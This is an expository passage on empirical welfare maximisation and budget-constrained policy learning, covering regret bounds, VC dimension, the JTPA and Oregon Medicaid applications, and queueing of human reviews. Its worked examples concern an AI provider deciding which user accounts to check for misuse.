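Kitagawa and Tetenov demonstrated EWM on the JTPA job-training experiment, whose data *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* describes as a benchmark for this kind of research. Their working paper uses data on 11,204 adults, each of whom had a two-thirds chance of becoming eligible for training and help finding a job. The outcome was total earnings over the next 30 months, with or without subtracting the programme's average cost of $774 for each person assigned to it.

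The rules could use years of education and the previous year's earnings. Kitagawa and Tetenov left out race, gender and age because policymakers usually can't use them. They also preferred characteristics that officials can verify, since the estimates would not hold if people could change their answers to get the treatment they wanted.

They compared two EWM rule classes with two plug-in rules. The simpler EWM class has one cut-off for education and one for earnings, and the other combines education and earnings in a linear score. One plug-in rule uses linear regression, and the other uses kernel regression, a flexible method that averages the outcomes of people with similar characteristics. Gains are per person in the whole population, compared with treating nobody.

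| Rule | Share treated, ignoring cost | Estimated gain | Share treated, $774 cost | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100% | $1,157 | 100% | $385 |
| EWM, two cut-offs | 93% | $1,277 | 83% | $687 |
| EWM, linear score | 90% | $1,408 | 90% | $712 |
| Plug-in, linear regression | 100% | $1,157 | 96% | $466 |
| Plug-in, kernel regression | 82% | $1,867 | 69% | $1,257 |

With the cost included, the EWM linear rule has an estimated gain of $712, compared with $466 for the plug-in rule based on linear regression. Both rules use linear scores, but the regression predicted larger benefits for people with higher past earnings, while the EWM rule gave priority to people with lower past earnings.

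The kernel plug-in rule has the highest estimated gains, but it is also the most flexible rule, so more of its result is probably due to chance. Kitagawa and Tetenov describe it as patchy and hard to use in public policy. In the published article, its estimated gains fell to $1,693 without the cost and $996 with it, according to *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2025). One likely reason is a change of sample. *Policy Learning with $\alpha$-Expected Welfare* (2025) gives the sample size as 9,223 people.

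Even with thousands of people, the estimates are imprecise. In the working paper, the 95% confidence interval for the EWM linear rule runs from $592 to $2,225 ignoring the programme's cost, and from −$107 to $1,532 including it. The 2025 reanalysis estimated what share of people the best possible rule would treat if the programme were free. Its main estimate was 89%, but the interval started at 73% and extended past 100%, so the best rule may be to treat everyone.

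## What does the regret bound promise, and how much data does it ask for?

Even with data on 11,204 people, Kitagawa and Tetenov could not be sure that their linear rule would repay the cost of the training. A provider planning a pilot needs to know beforehand how many accounts will be enough. Econometricians approach this question with a *regret bound*, an upper limit on how much welfare EWM loses on average by learning from a sample.

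For a learned rule Ĝ,

regret = W* − E[W(Ĝ)]

W* is the welfare of the best rule in the class, and the expectation averages over all the samples the provider could have drawn. In the three-group example, 20,000 checks on group B prevent 600 incidents among a million accounts, a gain of 0.0006 per account. The same checks on group A gain 0.0002 per account. If nine in ten pilots would lead the provider to choose B and the tenth would lead it to choose A, regret is 0.1 × 0.0004 = 0.00004 incidents per account, or 40 incidents a month.

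### How flexible is a rule class?

The more flexible the class, the more easily EWM fits chance patterns in the data. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can split into two groups in every possible way.

Suppose a rule checks every account with more than t flagged requests, and EWM chooses t. This class of rules has VC dimension 1, because some value of t will check or skip any single account, but no value will check the account with fewer flags and skip the one with more. If EWM can also choose whether to check accounts above or below the cut-off, the VC dimension is 2. The class then includes a rule for each of the four ways to check or skip two accounts with different flag counts, but no rule that checks only the middle one of three.

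A points score that combines flagged requests and account age amounts to drawing a straight line across a chart of the accounts and checking everyone on one side. Such lines can split three accounts in all eight ways, unless the three lie on one line. No set of four accounts can be split in all sixteen ways. If the four are at the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension is therefore 3, and each further characteristic in the score adds 1.

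A formula in Athey and Wager implies that a decision tree's complexity slightly more than doubles with each extra level of questions but grows only logarithmically with the number of characteristics. A provider can therefore let a shallow tree choose among many characteristics without needing much more data, but a deep tree requires far more.

### The upper bound

Write Wₙ(G) for the welfare of rule G as estimated from n accounts, and G* for the best rule in the class. Three lines show why EWM can't go far wrong if its estimates are good:

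W(G*) − W(Ĝ) = [W(G*) − Wₙ(G*)] + [Wₙ(G*) − Wₙ(Ĝ)] + [Wₙ(Ĝ) − W(Ĝ)]

≤ [W(G*) − Wₙ(G*)] + [Wₙ(Ĝ) − W(Ĝ)]

≤ 2 × the largest gap |Wₙ(G) − W(G)| over all rules in the class

The first line adds and subtracts the same quantities. The second line drops the middle bracket, which can't be positive because EWM chose the rule with the highest estimate, Ĝ. Each remaining bracket is the estimation error for one rule, so neither can exceed the largest error in the class. If every estimate is within 0.0001 of the truth, the learned rule falls short of the best one by at most 0.0002.

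For a single rule, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The largest error over a whole class of rules is bigger, because some rules will look good or bad by chance, but a low VC dimension limits this error by limiting how many different selections the rules can make. With 1,000 accounts, a class of VC dimension 3 can produce at most about 167 million different selections of whom to check, while an unrestricted class could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

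Kitagawa and Tetenov turn this reasoning into their main theorem:

worst-case regret ≤ C₁·(M/κ)·√(v/n)

Here v is the VC dimension and n is the number of accounts in the data. M is the width of the range of outcomes, which must lie between −M/2 and M/2. κ comes from the overlap condition, which requires every kind of account to have had a probability of at least κ of getting the check and at least κ of not getting it. If a coin flip decides who gets the check, κ is 1/2. C₁ is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the provider or its users.

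"Worst-case" means that the bound covers every population that meets the conditions, however the effects of checks vary between users. It also holds for every sample size. The theorem requires unconfoundedness and a random sample from the population to which the rule will apply, as well as bounded outcomes, overlap and a finite VC dimension.

A provider needs four times as many accounts to halve the bound, and twice as many to keep the same bound if it doubles the VC dimension. The theorem also assumes the provider knows the propensity score. When the provider has to estimate it, Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee generally improves more slowly than 1/√n. Athey and Wager recover the 1/√n rate with doubly robust scores, but only for large samples.

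### Could another method do better?

Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove a lower bound. Once n is at least 16v, any method of learning a rule from data has a worst-case regret of at least

½·e^(−2√2)·M·√(v/n) ≈ 0.03·M·√(v/n)

The proof constructs a hard-to-learn population with v equally common kinds of user, where a check either helps or harms each kind by the same small amount, M·√(v/n). Outcomes under the check are nearly coin flips, so this effect is only about 1.4 times the standard error of its estimate, and any method will often misjudge whether the check helps or harms a given kind. With more data the provider could detect that effect, but a population with slightly smaller effects would then be just as hard.

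Since both bounds are proportional to √(v/n), no method can have a worst-case guarantee that improves faster than EWM's under the same assumptions. But even with C₁ set to 1 and a coin-flip pilot, the upper bound is nearly 70 times the lower one. Nobody has shown that EWM has the lowest worst-case regret, and *Treatment choice with many covariate values* (Tetenov, 2017) lists this among the open questions.

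Learning is faster when few users have effects near zero. These are the users whose effects EWM is most likely to get wrong. Kitagawa and Tetenov express this as a *margin condition*:

P(|τ(X)| ≤ t) ≤ (t/η)^α for every t between 0 and η

A larger α means that fewer users are close to zero. If the class also contains the ideal rule, which checks exactly those users with a positive effect, worst-case regret is at most a constant times

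(v/n)^((1+α)/(2+α))

When effects are spread smoothly around zero, α is 1 and the exponent is 2/3. Cutting the bound to a tenth then takes about 32 times as much data, compared with 100 times under the basic theorem. As α grows, the first multiple approaches 10.

The relevant effect is net of the burden of the check. At $1,000 per incident and $6 per check, the net effect in the three-group example is +$4 in A, +$24 in B and −$5.50 in C. Every account's net effect is at least $4 from zero, so the condition holds for any α. However, the constant in the faster bound depends on the size of this gap, and Kitagawa and Tetenov don't calculate that constant, so a provider can't use the bound to plan a pilot.

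*Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (2017) finds a similar result for a fixed population, where regret can shrink faster than the standard error of the best available estimate of welfare. So a provider may know quite reliably whom to check but still be unsure how much the checks achieve.

At the other extreme, worst-case regret may not shrink at all as the sample grows. Jörg Stoye, another econometrician, proved in 2009 that this happens when a characteristic is continuous and any rule is allowed. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) explains why. If the provider records account age to the microsecond, its data will almost certainly contain no account of exactly the same age as the next user's. Unless the provider assumes that accounts of similar age respond similarly, the data contain no information about how that user would respond. The provider then minimises worst-case regret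 by ignoring the data and flipping a coin.

In practice, a provider would be willing to assume that a day's difference in age matters little. Stoye showed in 2012 that learning from similar users can make sense once there is a limit on how much characteristics affect outcomes. Kitagawa and Tetenov instead restrict the class of rules and measure regret against the best rule in that class. Tetenov argues that unrestricted rules are "an unreasonable benchmark for public policies", which often have to be simple enough to explain. This restriction lowers the standard that the learned rule has to meet, without making the ideal rule easier to find.

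### Applying the bound to rare harm

Suppose the provider runs a coin-flip pilot on 1,000,000 accounts and learns a points score from two characteristics, so that κ = 1/2 and v = 3. Let M = 1, which means scoring an incident as −1/2 and a clean record as +1/2. Set C₁ to 1 for illustration, and leave aside the limit on the number of checks, which changes the bound. Then

1 × (1/0.5) × √(3/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0035

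The best attainable gain is 0.0006, so a provider that checked nobody would lose only that much. The guarantee allows a loss almost six times as large.

The provider would need about 3.3 billion accounts to bring the bound down to a tenth of the gain, or 0.00006. Even this number is optimistic. The formula for C₁ in Kitagawa and Tetenov's proof contains another constant of unspecified size. If that constant is 1, C₁ is about 78, and the provider would need about 20 trillion accounts.

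The bound is so loose because it uses only the range of the outcomes, so it has to cover populations in which half of all accounts have incidents and estimates are much noisier than when harm is rare. We can get a more realistic figure from the variance of the scores that EWM adds up. With the coding from the eight-account pilot, an account scores 0 without an incident and +2 or −2 with one. Incidents occur in 0.376% of unchecked accounts and 0.248% of checked ones, or 0.312% on average, so the variance is about 4 × 0.00312 = 0.0125.

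The original formula uses (M/κ)² = 4 in place of this variance. Replacing 4 with 0.0125 gives √(3 × 0.0125/n), which falls to 0.00006 at about 10 million accounts.

If the provider scored a clean record as 1 and an incident as 0 without subtracting the mean, the required sample would return to about 3.3 billion accounts. Separately, if the pilot checked a random 1% of accounts instead of half, the variance would rise to about 0.25 and meeting the target would take about 210 million accounts.

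Athey and Wager's work supports the form of this calculation. Their bound for doubly robust scores is C·√(v·S/n), where S is the variance involved in estimating how much the best rule improves welfare. They also note that, in large samples, one can replace M/κ in Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound with

√E[Y²/(e(X)(1 − e(X)))]

In the example, this is the square root of 0.0125. But they don't specify C or how large a sample the result requires, so 10 million is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a guarantee. Their lower bound, whose constant is 0.33, implies that the hardest problems with this much noise would require at least about 1.1 million accounts.

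Manski's earlier bound contains no unknown constants. It applies when the provider sorts accounts into a few known groups and decides separately for each. In Opocher's version, regret is at most

(M·e^(−1/2)/2)·Σ P(x)·√(1/N₁ₓ + 1/N₀ₓ)

where P(x) is the share of accounts in group x, and N₁ₓ and N₀ₓ are the numbers of checked and unchecked accounts from that group. With a million accounts in groups A, B and C, this comes to about 0.00077, still more than the whole gain. Reaching 0.00006 would take about 163 million accounts.

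| Calculation | Accounts needed to bring regret down to a tenth of the gain |
|---|---|
| Kitagawa and Tetenov's upper bound, with C₁ = 1 | 3.3 billion |
| Manski's upper bound for three known groups | 163 million |
| Variance of the scores, with the constant set to 1 | 10 million |
| Athey and Wager's lower bound for the hardest problems | 1.1 million |

A particular population may need much less data than the worst case. Suppose the provider already knows the three groups and has enough checks for only one of the two small ones. In a coin-flip pilot on 100,000 accounts, it would see 2,000 from A and 2,000 from B. The two effects differ by two percentage points, and the estimate of that difference would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The provider would wrongly choose A about 9% of the time, so its regret would be about 0.00004, which meets the target. But a provider can't know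 beforehand that its own population needs so little data, and it usually has to discover the groups as well.

Rare but very large losses weaken the guarantee further. If the outcome is damage in dollars and a single account could cause $1 million in damage, M is at least $1 million, even if such cases almost never happen.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Regret can be zero while the checks achieve almost nothing, if every rule in the class is poor.

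A small regret also doesn't mean that the new rule beats the provider's current practice. Experienced reviewers may notice things that no simple score includes, and so could do better than the best rule in the class. If the current practice is a fixed rule, the provider can add it to the class. On average, EWM would then fall short of current practice by no more than the bound, but an unlucky pilot could still produce a worse rule.

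That average is over samples, as Opocher stresses, so the guarantee is about the procedure, not the particular rule a provider ends up with. Some recent methods give more weight to the uncertainty in the data at hand. One that Opocher describes, by Chernozhukov, Lee, Rosen and Sun, picks the rule with the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest estimate. Suppose one rule has an estimated gain of 0.0007 with a standard error of 0.0004, and another has an estimated gain of 0.0006 with a standard error of 0.0002. EWM chooses the first. If the limit is two standard errors below the estimate, their method chooses the second, because its limit is 0.0002 and the first rule's is −0.0001.

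A provider also can't use the theorem to check whether its assumptions hold. If reviewers picked accounts for reasons they didn't record, more data would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't remove the resulting bias. If users change their behaviour once the rule is in force, the pilot data no longer represent the population.

The theorem also assumes that accounts are independent, but the wikis lost good edits from people whom the account requirement barely affected. Davide Viviano has extended EWM to networks where checking one person affects that person's neighbours. According to Opocher, the bound for this extension grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), where N is the largest number of neighbours anyone has. Doubling N therefore nearly triples the bound if nothing else changes. This matters for businesses where one suspension can cut off many colleagues.

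### Choosing the class from the data

A provider has to decide how flexible a class to use. If Wₖ* is the welfare of the best rule in class k and W* is that of the best rule in any of the classes under consideration, the shortfall of the rule learned from class k has two parts:

W* − E[W(Ĝₖ)] = (W* − Wₖ*) + (Wₖ* − E[W(Ĝₖ)])

The first part is the *approximation error*, the loss from using a class that is too simple. The second is the *estimation error*, the regret within the class. A more flexible class usually reduces the approximation error and increases the estimation error.

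*Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan, 2018) proposes *penalised welfare maximisation* for choosing among classes of rules. The provider lists several classes, such as trees with one, two and three levels of questions, and finds the EWM rule in each. It then subtracts a penalty for overfitting from each rule's estimated welfare and uses the rule with the highest result. Without the penalty, the provider would always choose the rule from the most flexible class, because that rule would have the highest estimate.

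One penalty measures how well a class can fit noise. The provider flips the sign of each account's score at random and searches the class for the rule with the highest total. A class that still contains a rule with a high total gets a large penalty, because it would contain one for almost any data. The provider has to average over many rounds of random flips, which takes a lot of computing. A simpler option is to learn each class's rule from some of the accounts and compare the rules on the rest, though this leaves less data for learning.

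Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan prove that, if the best rule belongs to one of the classes, their method has nearly the same guarantee as if the provider had known which class to use. The bound includes an extra term that shrinks with 1/√n and grows very slowly with the number of classes. Even this term is large when harm is rare. With five classes, a million accounts, M = 1 and κ = 1/2, it is about 0.007 under their formula for the noise-based penalty, more than ten times the whole gain in the example. As with the main bound, the actual loss from choosing between a few classes is probably much smaller.

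The method can also handle some classes with infinite VC dimension. A provider might use such a class to check accounts whose flagged requests exceed a limit that rises with account age, without choosing the limit's shape in advance. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan approximate this kind of boundary with one straight segment, then two, then four and so on, and use the data to choose the number of segments.

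### Testing the rule on fresh accounts

Before using a learned rule widely, a provider can test it on accounts that were not used to learn it. The provider assigns checks to these accounts at random, calculates their scores, and adds up the scores of those that the rule would have checked. Dividing this sum by the number of all test accounts gives an unbiased estimate of the rule's gain, because the provider fixed the rule before seeing the results.

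Testing one rule takes much less data than guaranteeing that EWM will find a good one. Suppose the learned rule checks exactly group B. In a coin-flip test on 50,000 accounts, the estimated gain would have a standard error of about 0.0002, so the true gain of 0.0006 would be three standard errors from zero. The test accounts must be separate from the ones used to learn the rule. If the provider tries twenty rules on the test accounts and keeps the best one, it needs new accounts to measure that rule's gain.

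Showing that the new rule is better than the old one is harder. If the old rule checks group A, the difference in gain is 0.0004, and estimating it with a standard error of 0.00014 takes about 500,000 randomly chosen accounts. Only the 20,000 accounts in A and B affect the comparison, because neither rule checks C. The provider could therefore save a lot of effort by testing only accounts that the two rules treat differently.

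Sometimes a provider has a priority list but hasn't decided how many accounts to check. Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues developed *rank-weighted average treatment effects* for testing such lists. For each share q of accounts at the top of the list, the provider calculates

(average effect in the top q) − (average effect among all accounts)

and then takes a weighted average of these differences over all values of q. A list unrelated to the effects scores about zero. In the example, the average effect among all accounts is 0.00128. A list that starts with B has a difference of about 0.029 in the top 2%, and a list that starts with A has one of about 0.009. By the top 4%, the two lists contain the same accounts and have the same difference. A provider that can check only 2% of its accounts should therefore choose weights that emphasise the top of the list.

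The provider must also decide how strong the evidence for a new rule has to be before adopting it. Many companies would wait for a statistically significant improvement, which is very cautious. Opocher cites Tetenov's calculation for a simple choice between an existing treatment and a new one. By the worst-case standard, a one-sided test at the 5% level makes sense for someone who considers losses from adopting a worse treatment about 102 times as bad as equal losses from missing a better one. If the new checks are no more burdensome than the old ones, it is hard to see why a provider would weigh the two mistakes so differently.

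## How does a budget change the rule and its guarantee?

The regret bound assumes that the provider can check every account its rule selects. A provider with reviewers for only 20,000 accounts can't carry out a rule that selects 40,000, and the rule that looks best without a limit may be a poor choice under that budget.

### A fixed number of checks

When all checks use the same resources and the provider knows τ(x), effect-based targeting is the best rule. According to Pellatt's *PAC-Bayesian Treatment Allocation Under Budget Constraints* (2022), Debopam Bhattacharya and Pascaline Dupas showed in 2012 that if a share K of people can receive a treatment, this rule treats everyone whose effect is above the (1 − K) quantile. With K = 0.02, those are the 2% of users with the largest effects. The provider should still leave checks unused if they would do every remaining user more harm than good.

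Bhattacharya and Dupas applied their method to an experiment that randomly assigned insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against malaria, to rural households in Kenya. A 2007 study estimated that a net for every person at risk in sub-Saharan Africa would cost $2.5 billion, more than governments and donors were providing. Bhattacharya and Dupas treated the cost of a net as fixed and estimated who should get one when there weren't enough for everybody. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that this plug-in method has to respect the budget limit only on average over repeated samples, so the rule produced from any one sample could select too many households.

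EWM chooses from a fixed class of rules, and none of them may select exactly the right number of people. Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore assume that if a rule selects too many, the decision-maker draws lots among them. The welfare gain of a rule that selects the set G is then

V(G) = min{1, K/P(G)} · E[τ(X)·1{X ∈ G}]

where P(G) is the share of accounts selected. For a rule within the limit, the first factor is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary welfare gain. For a rule that selects twice as many accounts as the provider can check, the gain is halved.

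The table applies the formula to the three-group example, with 20,000 places and a million accounts.

| Accounts selected | Incidents averted with unlimited checks | Share of selected accounts checked | Incidents averted with 20,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 600 | All | 600 |
| A and B | 800 | Half | 400 |
| Everyone | 1,280 | 1 in 50 | 26 |

If the provider counted only incidents and ignored the limit, it would choose to check everyone. That rule is the worst of these rules once the provider has to choose at random which users to check.

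Drawing lots wastes some checks because it gives everyone selected the same chance. Suppose B had only 10,000 accounts. Selecting B alone would avert 300 incidents and leave half of the places empty. Selecting both A and B and drawing lots would avert (200 + 300) × 2/3, or about 333. If the provider checked all of B first and gave the remaining places to A, it would avert 400. A provider whose rule selects too many accounts should therefore look for a sensible way to rank them before drawing lots.

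To learn a rule under a capacity limit, EWM replaces P(G) with the share of the sample that the rule selects, and the expected effect with the average of the scores. Regret now means the shortfall from the best rule under the same limit. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that worst-case regret still shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

The proof is even simpler if the decision-maker knows how many people each rule would select. It can then discard the rules that select too many, and the original bound applies to the rest, since removing rules never makes a class more flexible. AI providers can often count how many accounts a rule would select because they have the recorded characteristics of every account, so they need the pilot only to estimate effects.

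### Checks that cost different amounts

Suppose the provider has $40,000 a month instead of a fixed number of places. It can spend the money on identity checks in group B at $2 each, or on human reviews in group A at $20 each. A human review cuts A's monthly incident rate from 10% to 5%.

| | Incidents averted per check | Cost per check | Checks for $40,000 | Incidents averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
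| Identity checks on B | 0.03 | $2 | 20,000 | 600 |
| Human reviews of A | 0.05 | $20 | 2,000 | 100 |

Each review prevents more harm than an identity check, so a provider that ranked accounts by effect alone would spend its whole budget on reviews. It should instead rank them by effect per dollar, which is 0.015 for B and 0.0025 for A, and would then avert six times as many incidents.

Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs*, prove that this ranking is best when the decision-maker can use any rule it likes. For each type of person they calculate

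ρ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] / E[C(1) − C(0) | X = x]

where C(1) and C(0) are the person's cost with and without treatment. The decision-maker treats people in descending order of ρ(x) until the money runs out or treatment stops being beneficial. If the money runs out partway through a group with the same ρ(x), it chooses among them at random.

The resource can also be time, such as days in a hospital bed or a reviewer's working day. Kalashnov and colleagues imagine a hospital with too few intensive-care beds. Some patients gain 10 percentage points in their chance of survival but need a bed for 20 days, while others gain 5 points and need one for 5 days. Over the long run, 100 beds save one patient every two days if they go to the first group, and one every day if they go to the second.

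The formula divides the average benefit by the average cost, which is different from averaging each person's own ratio. Suppose two equally common kinds of account look identical to the provider. Reviewing either averts 0.01 incidents, but one costs $1 to review and the other $99. The individual ratios are 0.01 and about 0.0001 incidents averted per dollar, which average about 0.005. But the provider can't tell the accounts apart, so it pays $50 on average to avert 0.01 incidents, and the correct ratio is 0.0002. Averaging the individual ratios would make these reviews look about 25 times as effective per dollar as they are.

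Ranking by ρ(x) also assumes that there is only one kind of check for each account. If the provider could use either check on group A, the identity check would avert 0.01 incidents for $2, or 0.005 per dollar, which is twice the rate for the review. But the review averts five times as many incidents, so a provider with a large budget would want to use it. The provider should compare the review's extra benefit with its extra cost, which gives 0.04 incidents for $18, or about 0.0022 per dollar. It should first pay for identity checks on B, then on A, and only then start replacing the checks on A with reviews.

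### Costs that are known only afterwards

Reviewers can't tell how long an account will take to review until they have read it. The provider therefore has to estimate review times from past cases, just as it estimates effects. A randomised pilot can provide data on both if staff record how long each review takes.

Kalashnov and colleagues directly estimate the ratio of average effect to average cost for each type of account, rather than estimating the two averages separately and dividing. The calculation is the same as in *instrumental variables* estimation, a standard method for measuring the effect of something people choose for themselves, so existing software can do it. Estimating the ratio directly helps when effects and costs are both hard to predict but rise and fall together, because the ratio then follows a simpler pattern than either.

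In their simulations, ignoring unpredictable costs did no harm because there was nothing to learn about them. When costs were predictable, ignoring them gave poor results, dividing the two estimates did better, and estimating the ratio directly did best.

They also used real data from Oregon, which held a lottery in 2008 for places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The benefit was the share of people who described their health as good, and the cost was the number of medicines prescribed. With a budget of one medicine per person, handing out places at random would raise the share in good health by an estimated 2.3 percentage points. Ranking people by effect alone would raise it by about 3.1 points, ranking them by a direct estimate of the ratio of effect to cost by 3.6, and ranking them by estimated effect divided by estimated cost by 3.8.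 The gains over random selection have standard errors of about half a point, so there is clear evidence that taking costs into account beats a lottery, but not that it beats ignoring them.

A ranked list makes it easy to control spending when costs become known quickly. The provider works down the list, adds up what it has spent and stops when the money is nearly gone. If the budget increases halfway through, the provider continues down the list. A provider that has to decide about flagged accounts one at a time, as they appear, has no full list to work through, so it needs to set a cut-off beforehand. It also needs one if bills arrive long after the checks, for example because users appeal. In both cases, the provider has to estimate the cut-off from earlier data and may overspend.

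Kalashnov and colleagues bound the resulting regret by

E[c(X)·|ρ(X) − ρ̂(X)|] + ρ̂_B·δ

where c(x) is the average extra cost of treating a person of type x, ρ̂ is the estimated ratio, ρ̂_B is the cut-off and δ is the amount left unspent per person. The first term is large if the ratios are badly wrong for expensive accounts. The second is the benefit the unspent money could have bought, and it becomes negative if the provider overspends.

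### Why simple rules can't guarantee both budget and benefit

If the provider wants a simple rule, such as a cut-off on account age, instead of a ranking, it can use EWM to choose one. The natural way to add a budget is to estimate each rule's cost from the pilot, discard the rules whose estimated cost exceeds the budget, and pick the remaining rule with the highest estimated welfare.

Sun shows that this can go wrong however large the pilot is. Suppose a provider demands a video interview from the owner of every account below a certain age, and pays only for interviews that take place. The demand prevents some misuse at every account age. Interviews with owners of accounts under 30 days old use up the budget exactly. Owners of accounts between 30 and 60 days old never turn up, so demanding interviews from them costs nothing, but it still prevents misuse because they abandon their accounts.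 The best cut-off is therefore 60 days.

The provider has only an estimate of the interview costs. About half the time, the estimate for accounts under 30 days old is slightly too high, so the provider chooses a cut-off just below 30 days and misses all the misuse it could have prevented among older accounts. The rest of the time, the estimate is slightly too low, so the provider chooses a cut-off just above 60 days and overspends. With more data, the amount overspent shrinks, but the provider still overspends about half the time. The loss from choosing 30 days instead of 60 doesn't shrink.

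Sun also proves that no other method can avoid this problem completely, because none can be both reliably within budget and reliably optimal across all plausible populations. A method is reliably within budget if, in large samples, it almost never selects a rule that overspends, whatever the population. It is reliably optimal if it almost never selects a rule that does noticeably worse than the best affordable one. A second population might have interview costs that are higher by too little for the pilot to detect. A method that reliably chooses 60 days in the first population will usually choose it in the second as well, where it breaks the budget. A method that avoids overspending in the second population has to give up the best rule in the first.

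The result depends on the existence of populations where the best rule uses exactly the whole budget and any affordable rule with a different cost is clearly worse. Sun argues that such cases are realistic, citing a review in which 14 of 133 welfare programmes had no net cost to the government. Such cases could also arise with identity checks, since people who walk away from a check use little staff time.

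Sun offers two alternatives. The cautious one considers only rules whose estimated cost is below the budget by at least a set multiple of the estimate's standard error. Sun chooses the multiple so that, in large samples, there is at most a 5% chance of considering any rule that overspends. In one version of Sun's Medicaid application, the multiple was 2.56. It is larger than for an ordinary 5% test because the guarantee covers every rule in the class at once.

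The alternative is a *trade-off rule*, which allows overspending if the benefit is large enough. It chooses the rule that maximises

estimated welfare − λ·max{0, estimated cost − budget}

where λ is the welfare the decision-maker requires for each dollar of overspending. If averting an incident is worth $1,000, λ is 0.001 incidents per dollar, so the provider exceeds its budget only when every extra $1,000 averts at least one incident. In large samples, this method reliably achieves at least as much welfare as the best affordable rule, and the overspending is no more than the extra welfare divided by λ. Sun leaves open whether its regret shrinks as fast as possible.

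### Sun's Medicaid application

Sun tested these methods on 10,135 people from the Oregon lottery. Oregon's existing rule covered adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level. Sun asked whether different income limits for people with different numbers of children could improve health without raising the cost per enrollee. Costs were uncertain because some eligible people never enrol and others need a lot of care.

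Eligibility raised the share of people reporting good health by 10.3 percentage points among those with one child, 3.1 points among those with none and 1.5 points among those with two or more. Compared with the existing rule, each person without children cost an estimated $651 more, and each person with two or more children cost an estimated $275 less. These cost estimates were imprecise, with standard errors of $138 and $150 respectively.

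The rule found by inserting the estimated costs cut the income limit for childless people far below the existing one, and its estimated cost was $0.60 below the budget. The trade-off rule, based on a value of $60,000 for moving one person into good health, raised the limits for people with children and exceeded the budget by an estimated $110.

Sun then treated the 10,135 people as the whole population, drew 500 random samples from them and applied each method to every sample.

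| Method | Samples in which it overspent | Samples in which it did worse than the best affordable rule | Average welfare lost | Average cost relative to budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert estimated costs | 35.4% | 87.0% | 6% | −$3 |
| Cautious rule | 8% | 98.6% | 60% | −$57 |
| Trade-off rule | 79.6% | 37.6% | −2% (a gain) | +$105 |

The cautious rule gave up 60% of the attainable health gain and still overspent more often than the intended 5%, because its guarantee holds only in large samples. The trade-off rule also fell short of its guarantee. The best affordable rule improved the health of 3.8% of people, so improving on that by 2% adds about 0.08 percentage points. At $60,000 per person, this gain is worth about $45, less than half of the average overspending.

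Inserting estimated costs has the weakest theoretical support of the three methods, but here it lost only 6% of the welfare and spent slightly less than the budget on average. An AI provider that can absorb a small overrun might reasonably start with it. If overspending is unacceptable, stopping when the money runs out is probably better than leaving a large safety margin, as long as costs become known quickly enough.

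### Votes, repeated checks and minimum coverage

Pellatt's method weights all the rules in a class instead of picking one, giving much more weight to rules with high estimated welfare after a penalty for their cost. If rules with 70% of the weight would check an account, the provider checks it with probability 70%. By varying the penalty, the provider can see roughly what different budgets would achieve. The method has finite-sample bounds on the true cost of each setting and on how far its welfare falls short of that of the best rules of similar cost. It also allows for treatments that save money on some people. But two users with identical records may be treated differently, which would be hard to explain to the one asked for a passport.

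Providers can also check the same user more than once, for example by demanding identification first and reviewing the account later if problems continue. Money spent on the first check is then unavailable for the second, and the first check may change how well the second works. *Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Assignment Rules under Policy Constraints* (Sakaguchi, 2022) extends EWM to such sequences with two methods. One starts with the last decision and works backwards. It is faster, but it is reliable only if the class contains the ideal rule for the later stages. The other chooses the rules for all stages together. Sakaguchi adapts this second method to a shared budget, with bounds on regret and overspending that hold with high probability.

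Rules that decide a sequence of checks need more data. If a coin flip decides each of two checks, only a quarter of the pilot accounts will have followed any particular two-stage rule, so each of those accounts has to count as four in the estimate.

A law or contract might also require a provider to check a minimum share of accounts. Cerulli (2026), in *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, shows that the best rule then checks an account if

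τ(x) + ν ≥ λ·c(x)

where c(x) is the cost of the check, λ is the price of using up the budget and ν is a bonus for each additional account checked. Here ranking by effect per dollar can fail. Suppose λ is 0.002 and ν is 0.004. A $20 check that averts 0.03 incidents falls short, because 0.034 is less than 0.04. A $2 check that averts 0.001 incidents qualifies, because 0.005 is more than 0.004, although it achieves only a third as much per dollar. In effect, the requirement pushes the provider towards cheap checks that do little. Ranking by effect per dollar remains approximately right if all checks cost the same or if the provider would have met the minimum anyway.

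### Human review as a queue

All these methods assume that the effect of checking one account does not depend on how many others the provider checks. This assumption often fails for human review, because accounts have to wait for a reviewer.

Suppose one reviewer completes ten reviews a day on average, and both the arrival of accounts and the length of reviews vary at random. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time until a decision is 1/(10 − a) days, where a is the average number of accounts sent each day. Suppose also that an immediate review would prevent 0.05 incidents, spread evenly over the next 30 days, and that a late review prevents only those that would have happened after it.

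| Accounts sent per day | Average time until a decision | Incidents averted by 100 days of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 39.3 |
| 9 | 1 day | 43.5 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 44.3 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 33.8 |

Reviewing 9.9 accounts a day instead of 9.5 gives less protection, because the extra accounts delay the other reviews. The provider should therefore set K somewhat below the number of reviews its staff could complete if they were never idle. It can also first review the accounts with the largest effect per minute of review, so that the longest waits fall on accounts where delay matters less.

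A small pilot would miss this problem because reviewers with only a few accounts a day respond almost at once, so the estimated effect would be too high for a busier system. The pilot should run at roughly the workload the provider plans to use later.

Some providers suspend access while they review an account, as OpenAI may do with suspicious security work. A delay in review then weakens protection only slightly, but it locks harmless users out for longer. At 9.9 accounts a day, they would lose access for ten days on average instead of one or two.

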